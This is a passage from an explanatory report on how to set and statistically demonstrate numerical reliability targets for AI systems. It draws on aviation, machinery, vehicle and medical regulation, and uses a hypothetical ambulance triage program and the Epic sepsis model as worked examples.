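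Even that calculation has no good starting point for software, because code doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. Manufacturers could once find design errors in simple systems by testing them exhaustively. The FAA says this may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all their possible states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. It lets manufacturers use development assurance instead, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The process must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. Regulators therefore largely presume that aircraft software is reliable because of the way engineers developed it.

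### Safety integrity levels for machinery

The four reliability levels in IEC 61508, known as safety integrity levels, work in a similar way. An international committee of engineers set them, with one scale for functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that work often or continuously:

| Level | Failure probability each time, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
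|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The hourly scale would apply to the ambulance program, because life-threatening calls come in several times a day. Five missed calls a year is about 0.0006 an hour, more than fifty times the highest rate that level 1 allows. Measured per call, the program's limit of one in 1,000 would instead lie on the border between levels 2 and 3. The high hourly rate doesn't make the target reckless, since the control room handles nearly sixty calls an hour and nine out of ten missed calls don't end in an avoidable death. But a provider that borrows a number from another field has to keep its unit and check that "failure"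 means the same thing in both fields.

Engineers calculate the failure rate of hardware from data on its components. For software, the standard instead recommends development and testing techniques for each level, much as aviation does. "Level 3 software" is therefore software that engineers developed with the methods for level 3, whether or not anyone has measured how often it fails.

### Automated vehicles and the footnote

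Regulation 2022/1426 comes closest in EU law to setting a numerical safety target for an AI-based product. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, "could be considered" when fully automated vehicles enter the market.

The figure is only indicative. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and may choose another measure, as long as it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The JRC lists injury rates, collision rates and impact energy as alternatives. The authority that approves the vehicle type then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

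According to the JRC, the figure came from aggregated data on current road accidents in the EU, which include crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The JRC acknowledges that the figure doesn't account for careful drivers or the state of the art, although under the regulation manufacturers are supposed to consider both where data exist. The only number in the rule is therefore probably more lenient than the standard in its main text, and a manufacturer that adopted it without adjustment would be matching the average safety of today's roads.

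Unlike aviation authorities, the JRC expects manufacturers to estimate the remaining risk largely from driving data and simulation. It describes three methods, which they can combine:

- simulate many variations of ordinary and critical traffic situations, and weight the results by how often each situation occurs
- replay recordings of real journeys with the current version of the software, and estimate how many collisions it would have had
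- test on real roads, but split the target into smaller ones that are easier to demonstrate

The last method, also used in aviation, relies on components failing independently. If a crash requires both the camera and the radar to miss a pedestrian, the manufacturer can test each sensor against a much less strict target and multiply the failure rates. But thick fog or an odd-shaped load might make both fail at once, and the multiplied figure would then understate the risk. The JRC recommends supporting the numbers with qualitative arguments, partly because the remaining dangers tend to arise in rare and unusual conditions.

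The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March but left the footnote unchanged. It allows unlimited production of cars that park themselves, whereas the EU had previously capped fully automated vehicles at 1,500 registrations a year for each type. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these parking systems, which may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. An absolute rule is easier to justify here because a slow car can nearly always stop in time.

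### Performance goals for medical devices

Medical regulators depend more on direct testing, since every patient in a trial is a test case. When a trial has no comparison group, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may compare the result with a performance goal, which is a safety or effectiveness figure set in advance.

A regulator that sets a minimum accuracy must also decide how strong the proof should be, and that choice can determine whether a system passes. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. The goals in its main trial were to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and to clear more than 82.5% of those without it. The software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. But the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not prove with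 that confidence that the true rate was above 85%. If the FDA had required such proof, the software would have failed.

The European Commission has already set such numbers itself. Its 2022 common specifications for the highest-risk laboratory tests require manufacturers to try an HIV antibody screening test on at least 5,000 blood donors. The test must correctly clear at least 99.5% of the uninfected donors and detect every one of several hundred samples known to be positive. The Commission could set these numbers because the test's intended purpose is narrow, everyone agrees on what an error is, and laboratories can obtain confirmed samples. Ranking emergency calls meets these conditions less well than HIV screening, but much better than marking essays.

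### Applying these regimes to machine learning

Aviation and machinery standards rest on the presumption that software is reliable if engineers developed it well. Machine learning weakens that presumption. In conventional software, an engineer can trace code back to the requirement it fulfils. A trained model learns its behaviour from data, and no one can point to the part of it that implements "recognise a runway in rain".

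EASA (2026) described this problem to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. A model's performance depends heavily on the data, and engineers may not be able to describe its behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. EASA still insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It wants more evidence about how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the conditions of use, and how well the model performs on new or disturbed inputs.

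EASA published its first detailed proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The testing duties in the AI Act don't bind aircraft manufacturers directly, so corresponding requirements will reach aviation partly through this proposal. EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which develops the technical guidance further.

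The amount of evidence required will depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that acts under human oversight, and AI that operates with little or no human involvement in real time. A software tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. This exemption would be of little use for the ambulance program, because a call-taker who rechecked every ranking would hardly need the program.

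If the old targets stay in place, a machine learning component probably can't meet the strictest of them alone. Designers will have to surround it with conventional safeguards, such as a simple monitor that rejects implausible outputs. These safeguards limit the effects of the model's failures, so the model itself may only need to meet a less strict failure rate that tests can demonstrate.

Machinery standards are at an earlier stage. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults and advises against it at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. The international committee on AI standards is developing a series on functional safety and AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which Portail Qualité still listed as unfinished in July 2026. A 2024 technical report on the subject sorted AI components into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle,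 those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. Manufacturers don't yet have a recognised procedure for claiming a safety integrity level for a component in the last class.

### Whether discrimination can have an acceptable rate

All these targets concern death and injury. The AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, and it defines those risks, too, as a combination of probability and severity. On a literal reading, a provider of recruitment software would have to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

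Many lawyers would object to asking how much risk is acceptable. EU law forbids employers to treat applicants worse because of their sex or ethnic origin, with only narrow exceptions. Outside those exceptions, an employer who rejects even one woman in 10,000 because she is a woman breaks the law. Some rights, such as the right not to suffer degrading treatment, allow no exceptions.

But a provider can't avoid numbers altogether. Even a fair tool will, by chance, reject slightly more qualified women than men in some tests and slightly fewer in others. If the provider demanded a difference of exactly zero, nearly every fair tool would fail. The provider therefore needs to allow some tolerance to tell a real difference from chance.

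An acceptance criterion also doesn't make the remaining harm lawful. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard follows the Act in defining a "serious incident" to include any death a system causes and any breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights. If the ambulance program causes one avoidable death in two years, it has met the company's target, but the family may still have a claim. The criterion determines only whether the company may release the product, given what it knows.

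Discrimination does differ from accidents in that a company may know before release which group will lose out. Nobody knows in advance which callers the ambulance program will fail, but a recruitment company can test its tool on men and women separately. If it finds that one group fares worse and releases the tool anyway, it can't describe the result as bad luck. Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply, half of them women, and the tool wrongly rejects 10% of the men and 15% of the women. The overall error rate is 12.5%, so the tool would meet a ceiling of 15%, even though 250 more women than men would have lost their chance of a job.

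The law does allow some weighing when a neutral rule disadvantages a group. A requirement to work night shifts may exclude more women than men, and an employer can justify it by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The test is whether a less harmful rule would achieve the same aim, which is closer to "as low as reasonably practicable" than to a fixed ceiling.

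Regulators have used numerical thresholds for discrimination, but mostly to decide when to investigate. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's. The tool in the example accepts 85% of qualified women and 90% of qualified men, a ratio of 94%, so it would easily pass despite the 250 additional rejections. The rule is a useful warning sign, but it would be far too generous as a definition of acceptable discrimination.

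The European guidance is unfinished. The draft standard's non-binding annex on fundamental rights has parts on how protection varies between rights and on setting criteria for interferences with them. The committee is also preparing a technical report on assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights, according to Portail Qualité.

In the meantime, a recruitment provider could release its system only if the upper confidence bound on the difference in wrongful rejection rates between groups is below a small figure, such as one percentage point. It could also commit to finding the cause of any real difference it later confirms, even one below that limit, and either correcting it or showing that the law allows it.

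## How many tests a reliability claim needs

The ambulance company's acceptance criterion requires it to show, with 95% confidence, that its program downgrades no more than one life-threatening call in 1,000. The simplest way is a zero-failure test. The company decides in advance how many life-threatening calls to use, runs the program on them, and accepts it only if it downgrades none.

### The zero-failure formula

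Suppose the program's true failure probability is p. It then ranks any one life-threatening call correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent calls in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A program with a p of 0.001, exactly at the limit, would get through 100 calls without a failure 90% of the time, so a clean run of 100 proves very little. It would get through 1,000 calls 37% of the time. The company needs a test so long that such a program would pass only 5% of the time:

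(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p.

| Permitted failure probability | Failure-free cases needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
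| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | About 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

Making the limit ten times stricter makes the test ten times longer. Raising the confidence level to 99% adds less, since the company would need 4,603 calls instead of 2,995.

Only life-threatening calls count towards the 2,995, because the failure can't happen on any other call. They make up 1% of the service's traffic, so a random sample would need about 300,000 calls, or seven months' worth, and someone would have to identify the life-threatening ones. It would take less work to start from hospital records of patients who turned out to be critically ill and trace their calls, provided this doesn't leave out certain kinds of emergency.

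A company with fewer calls can use the formula in reverse. After n calls without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 1,000 such calls support a claim that the rate is at most about 0.003.

The 95% means that a program which breaches the limit would fail this test at least 95% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the program meets the limit.

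The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 already uses the same calculation to set how far a car must drive without a hazardous event, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the calculation to eight sets of prompts that developers use to test language models for safety. The largest has 2,100 prompts, too few to support a claim that a model responds harmfully to at most one prompt in 1,000. A model with exactly that failure rate would get a perfect score 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts.

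### Allowing some failures

A test can pass a program that fails too often, which engineers call the consumer's risk, or reject one that is good enough, which they call the producer's risk. The zero-failure formula limits the consumer's risk to 5% but does not limit the producer's risk.

The risk of rejecting a good program can be very large. A program with a p of 0.0005, half the permitted value, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 calls without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a p of about one in 58,000. Rejecting a good program harms callers as well as the company, because the dispatchers go on missing 2% of life-threatening calls.

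The company can reduce the producer's risk by running a longer test and allowing a few failures. It needs about 4.7/p cases if it allows one failure and 6.3/p if it allows two. All the tests below keep the consumer's risk at 5%:

| Failures allowed | Life-threatening calls needed | Chance of passing if p is 0.0005 | Chance of passing if p is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
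| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | About 19,440 | 82% | Over 99% |

The right choice depends on how reliable the company thinks its program is. If development tests suggest a p of 0.0001, allowing one failure is probably worth the 1,747 extra calls. If they suggest 0.0005, the company needs nearly four years of the service's life-threatening calls for a good chance of passing, and it might be better to improve the program first. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which derives sample sizes for testing AI systems, also plans for the case where the true failure probability is about half the permitted one.

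The company must choose the number of allowed failures before it starts. Suppose it plans a zero-failure test, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,742 calls as if it had planned to allow one. A program at the limit then has two chances to pass, and the consumer's risk rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

If a test produces failures, the company can calculate the upper bound with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is exact and gives the same answer as the zero-failure formula when there are none. *Lumos* (2025) describes how to certify systems built on language models this way, by drawing random prompts, counting the acceptable responses, and reporting the bound.

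Comparing two systems takes more test cases than showing that one system's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to show that a model's rate of harmful responses is below 1%. A developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% rate. A provider that has to measure the existing system and prove that its own is better may therefore need a much larger test than one that only has to meet a fixed limit.

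### Why each group needs its own sample

In the invented ambulance service, 500 of the 5,000 people who make life-threatening calls each year speak the local language poorly. A random sample of 2,995 such calls would include about 300 from this group. If the program ranked all 300 correctly, the upper bound on p for the group would be about 1%, ten times the limit. A program that failed 1% of these callers and nobody else would have an overall p of 0.001, which equals the limit.

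The company needs 2,995 life-threatening calls from this group to make the same claim about it as about callers in general. One service would take six years to receive that many, so the company would have to pool recordings from several services.

Testing ten groups would take almost 30,000 calls, and a good program, with a p of 0.0001 in every group, would pass all ten zero-failure tests only 5% of the time. Allowing two failures in each group raises this to 77%, but the company then needs about 63,000 calls.

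A reliability claim that covers several groups doesn't need a stricter confidence level, as long as the program has to pass in every group. A program that breaches the limit for one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test.

Groups also overlap. Four age bands, three levels of language ability and five types of emergency make sixty combinations, which would take about 180,000 calls. The company can't test them all to this standard, so it should concentrate on groups for which it has some reason to expect different results, such as callers whose speech the program transcribes badly. For the rest, it could accept a weaker limit of 0.003, which would take about 1,000 calls per group without a failure. It should report that figure, because an overall result of 0.001 would mislead those callers about how much the company knows about them.

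### Why testing alone can't prove one in a billion

At the bottom of the first table the numbers stop being practical. Two papers from 1993 developed this into a general argument about software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would fail once every ten billion hours on average, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

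The two NASA researchers then considered a common shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain cause failures less often and are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

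Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found many more joint failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different teams' programs fail on the same ones. Engineers therefore have to measure joint failures directly, which requires the long test they were trying to avoid.

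*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

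Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the 400-year figure silly, because a fleet of 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. It could cover 275 million miles in under six months. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size is almost certainly in public use already, so other road users would bear the risk while the evidence is collected. The manufacturer would also have to keep the software unchanged for the whole period.

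The argument matters more for some systems than for others. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They also objected to engineers who cited their work to defend certification based on good practice alone, and argued that if testing can't establish a claim, the honest conclusion is that confidence in it is limited. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

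Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their flight target would take only about 1.3 years. The ambulance program fits this exception because it gets a life-threatening call about every two hours but can process recordings much faster. Its testing is limited by the supply of real calls that doctors have reviewed, rather than by computing time.

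To test a limit of 0.001, the company needs about seven months of life-threatening calls from one service, which is feasible. To keep avoidable deaths across twenty services to 0.5 a year, it would need a limit of at most 0.00005, which would take about 60,000 calls to test. One service would take twelve years to receive that many, but all twenty together would take seven months. Testing a limit of one in a billion would take one service 600,000 years. The limits argument therefore doesn't excuse the company from testing at 0.001, though it would be a good reason to distrust a competitor that claimed one in a billion.

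### Using what the company already knows

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything the company knew before the test, such as the results of development tests and the record of its earlier products. Bayesian methods include this knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of p. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results to get the probability that p is below 0.001, which is what most people want to know.

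The prior is hard to choose. When failures are rare, there is little data to correct a bad choice, so the answer can depend heavily on assumptions the assessor made for mathematical convenience. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, with no prior evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves which prior that is in several situations.

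Suppose the company's assessor is 90% sure, before the final test, that p is no more than 0.0001. The least favourable prior puts that 90% on a p of exactly 0.0001, the worst value the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 0.001, where the program breaches the limit but a test is least likely to catch it. After n calls without a failure, the assessor's confidence that p is at most 0.001 is:

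0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% at 830 calls, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure test. If the assessor were 50% sure at the start, the company would need 3,270 calls, and at 10% it would need 5,710. A conservative assessment can therefore require less testing or more, depending on how sure the assessor is at the start. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. The 275 million miles fell to 69 million for an assessor who was 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but rose to 476 million for one who was 10% sure.

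The assessor can run fewer tests only because they started out 90% sure. A program exactly at the limit would get through 830 calls without a failure 44% of the time, so passing the test is weak evidence by itself. An assessor who started out 95% sure wouldn't need to test at all.

It is also hard to justify being 90% sure. That confidence could come from the company's record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But the company would have needed about 30,000 clean cases for each of the eight earlier programs to know that its p was below 0.0001. Few companies have such records, and the new program would also have to be very similar to the old ones.

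A single failure can also eliminate the advantage. In an example from Zhao and colleagues with one fatal crash, the conservative method required 3.9 billion miles, while an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior required 1.2 billion.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They worked out the worst-case probability that software will run without failure, which may be more useful to a buyer than a bound on p.

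### Stopping early

A test with a fixed number of calls wastes effort on programs that are obviously good or bad. In a sequential test, the company checks the result after every call and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s.

The company could use it to decide between a p of 0.0001, which it hopes for, and 0.001, with about a 5% risk of each error. After each call, the company calculates how much more likely the results so far would be under one value than under the other. The program passes after 3,270 calls if it never fails. One failure raises the total to about 5,830 calls. If the program fails twice within about the first 1,840 calls, the company ends the test and rejects it.

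The main advantage is a much lower producer's risk. A program with a p of 0.0001 passes this test about 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the zero-failure test, and usually needs only slightly more calls. Unlike the company that extended its test after seeing a failure, this one set its rules for continuing before the test began, and the calculation accounts for them.

Programs whose failure rate is close to the limit take longer to test. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses sequential testing to check whether a model's answers to a prompt fail more often than a set limit allows. It shows that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the failure rate and the limit, so halving that distance requires about four times as many samples. The company should therefore set a maximum test length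 and treat a program that reaches it as having failed.

### Reducing what the test has to show

Another reply to the limits argument is to require less reliability from the AI component. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surrounding system so that no software has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

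The ambulance company could add a simple checker that alerts a call-taker whenever a caller uses a phrase such as "not breathing". If the checker caught nine in ten of the calls that the program wrongly downgrades, the program itself could be allowed to miss up to one call in 100, and 299 clean calls would be enough to show that it doesn't miss more.

The company must also show that the checker catches nine in ten of the emergencies the program misses. Catching nine in ten emergencies in general isn't enough, because a caller who describes a heart attack as indigestion may well mislead both the program and the checker. By the same formula, the company needs 29 misses, and the checker must catch all of them. A program that misses one life-threatening call in 100 produces 29 misses in about 2,900 such calls, so adding the checker saves almost no testing.

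Adding a second layer reduces the testing needed only if the company can establish by other means how well that layer works. This is more realistic for a simple mechanism than for a trained model. A system that brings a car to a safe stop, for example, may be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

Mathematical proof can similarly reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion failure-free runs. If engineers can prove the program correct for 99.9% of the inputs it will receive, they only have to show a failure rate of one in a million on the rest, which takes about three million runs. Such proofs are much harder to obtain for a large trained model than for conventional code.

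Developers can also aim their tests at the inputs most likely to cause failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave language models school mathematics problems with varying names and numbers. On a juggling problem, 82% of one model's failures occurred when two-sevenths of the balls were blue. By sampling such cases more often and correcting for this afterwards, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate a failure rate with the same precision. They also found that one model failed 2.4 times as often as another, although both scored above 99.9%.

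The correction works because the researchers wrote the templates and knew how often each problem would occur. The ambulance company doesn't know this for emergency calls. It could divide them into classes, such as strokes or calls from children, and weight the results by how common each class is, but mistakes in the weights would carry over into the estimate of p. Testers of driving systems often concentrate on dangerous scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) found that neither this approach nor simply driving many miles is always better.

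### What the numbers assume

These calculations assume that the test calls resemble real ones. They also rely on four other assumptions, and they can be badly wrong when one of those fails.

The cases must be independent. One motorway crash can produce a dozen calls, and a program that handles the first correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. Kaur uses a standard approximate correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If the 2,995 calls came in clusters of five with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as only about 1,000 independent calls, and the upper bound would be about 0.003 instead of 0.001. The company can largely avoid this problem by using one call per incident, but subtler links, such as all the recordings coming from one winter, are harder to remove. *The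 Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

Systems built on language models can respond differently to the same input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run of one model gave the same verdict as the majority of twenty runs for only 92.5% of prompts. Repeated runs therefore help a company find out which calls are dangerous. But running 599 calls five times each does not produce 2,995 independent cases, so testing a new call improves the estimate of the overall failure rate more than rerunning an old one.

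The system must also stay the same. If the company updates the program after 2,000 clean calls, how much those calls count towards the new version depends on how sure the company is that the update did not make the program worse. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that was updated after driving the 69 million miles required in their earlier example. An assessor who was 99% sure that the new version was no worse would require another 19 million miles. One who was only 80% sure would require about 170 million, more than for the original car, because that assessor no longer has any direct reason to believe that the new version meets the stricter engineering target.

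Third, the labels must be correct. If the reviewing doctors overlook one in five of the program's wrong downgrades, the company needs 3,744 clean calls instead of 2,995. Wrongly recorded failures are worse for the company. If the doctors record a failure in one of every 1,000 correctly ranked calls, even a perfect program would pass the zero-failure test only 5% of the time. Developers of language models increasingly use another model to judge the answers, which makes large tests affordable but adds the judge's own errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) has humans check a small sample to measure how often the judge is wrong, then uses that error rate to adjust the pass mark for the large sample.

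Labels also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. Salako and Muhammad found that if the records show only that the monitor failed, not how, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. The ambulance company should therefore record missed emergencies separately from false alarms.

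Finally, the company can use its test data only once. If the program fails and engineers correct it using the calls it got wrong, it will probably pass a retest on the same calls, even if it is no better on new ones. The company needs a fresh sample for each attempt, but even then, repeated attempts make it more likely that a version will pass by luck. If the company tested ten versions on ten fresh samples, each version with a p of exactly 0.001, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass.

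## Designing tests that predict behaviour in real use

The ambulance company can draw conclusions about future callers from 2,995 clean test calls only if the test resembles the work of a real control room. Statistics can't guarantee that resemblance. It depends on how the company describes the conditions of use, how it selects and labels the calls, how it keeps them separate from its training data, and where and with whom it runs the test. Mistakes in these choices usually make a program look better than it is.

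### Describing the conditions of use

A provider should start by describing in writing the situations in which the system will be used. For the ambulance program, this covers languages, accents, phone lines, background noise and kinds of emergency, as well as how many calls arrive at once and what the call-takers see on their screens. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard also ties performance to the context in which people use the system.

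Test designers can easily describe the inputs and forget the times when the system gives no answer. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a Danish trial, software that listens for cardiac arrests processed only 169,049 of 226,130 emergency calls because of downtime. A test on recordings would not have revealed this. If the ambulance program met the company's limit whenever it ran but was down for a quarter of all calls, and dispatchers handled those calls alone with their usual 2% error rate, about 0.6% of life-threatening calls would get too low a rank. That is nearly six times the limit.

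The company can find such gaps by comparing its description with a few months of control-room logs. If many logged calls don't fit the description, it has to widen the test or narrow the intended purpose.

### Drawing cases that match those conditions

The safest sample is all calls in a given period, or a random selection of them. Developers often use convenient samples instead, such as recordings with clear sound and complete records, which tend to be the easy cases. Tracing calls back from hospital records has a similar weakness, because it leaves out patients who died before reaching a hospital.

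A sample of only life-threatening calls also can't show how many false alarms the program raises. The Danish software recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests and raised no alert on 97.4% of other calls. But fewer than one call in a hundred concerned a cardiac arrest, so only 17.8% of its alerts were correct. On a test set with equal numbers of arrests and other calls, 97% of the same software's alerts would have been correct. The ambulance company therefore needs one sample of life-threatening calls to count missed emergencies and another with the usual mix of calls to count false alarms.

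To check whether a sample is representative, the company can compare it with the logs by time of day, patient's age, call length and kind of emergency. It can also train a simple model to tell test calls from logged calls. If that model does much better than guessing, the two sets of calls differ systematically. Neither check will detect differences in things that nobody recorded.

### Keeping test data apart from training data

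A program that has seen the test calls during training may have memorised the answers. Splitting the recordings at random doesn't fully prevent this, because calls about the same crash may end up in both the training set and the test set. The company should keep all calls about one incident or one patient in the same set. It should also train the program on older calls and test it on more recent ones, because in real use it will handle calls made after those it was trained on.

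Sometimes an input reveals the answer. For example, a call record might include a note that the dispatcher typed after deciding to send a crew with sirens. A program that uses the note will do very well in the test but much worse in the control room, where it has to rank the call before anyone writes the note. Suspiciously good results are the usual sign. The company can confirm the problem by removing the input and checking whether accuracy drops sharply, and can prevent it by giving the program only the information available at the time of the decision.

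Developers weaken a test if they reuse it to choose between versions of a system, so it helps if someone outside the development team holds the test set and releases only the final result.

### Checking the labels

Each test call needs a correct answer, and the most convenient source is often unreliable. If the company used the categories that dispatchers chose, a program that copied their decisions would get a perfect score while missing the same 2% of emergencies they missed. Hospital diagnoses are better, but some patients are stable on arrival only because the ambulance came quickly.

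The company could have two doctors review each call independently, without seeing the program's ranking, and ask a third to settle disagreements. If the first two disagree on one call in twenty, a measured failure rate of one in 1,000 depends mostly on how the third doctor settled those calls. Dropping all disputed calls would make the labels cleaner but the test too easy, because the calls doctors disagree on are probably also hard for the program.

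### Testing at sites not used in development

A well-known failure in American hospitals involved several of these mistakes. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

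Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, its AUROC was only 0.63. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the tool's lower accuracy. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores generated after the clinician intervened.

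*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the model found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A provider that tested at only one outside site could have got a result anywhere in that range.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It outperformed the first version at all of them, but not to the same degree:

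| Health system | AUROC | Score at which the model catches 60% of included cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
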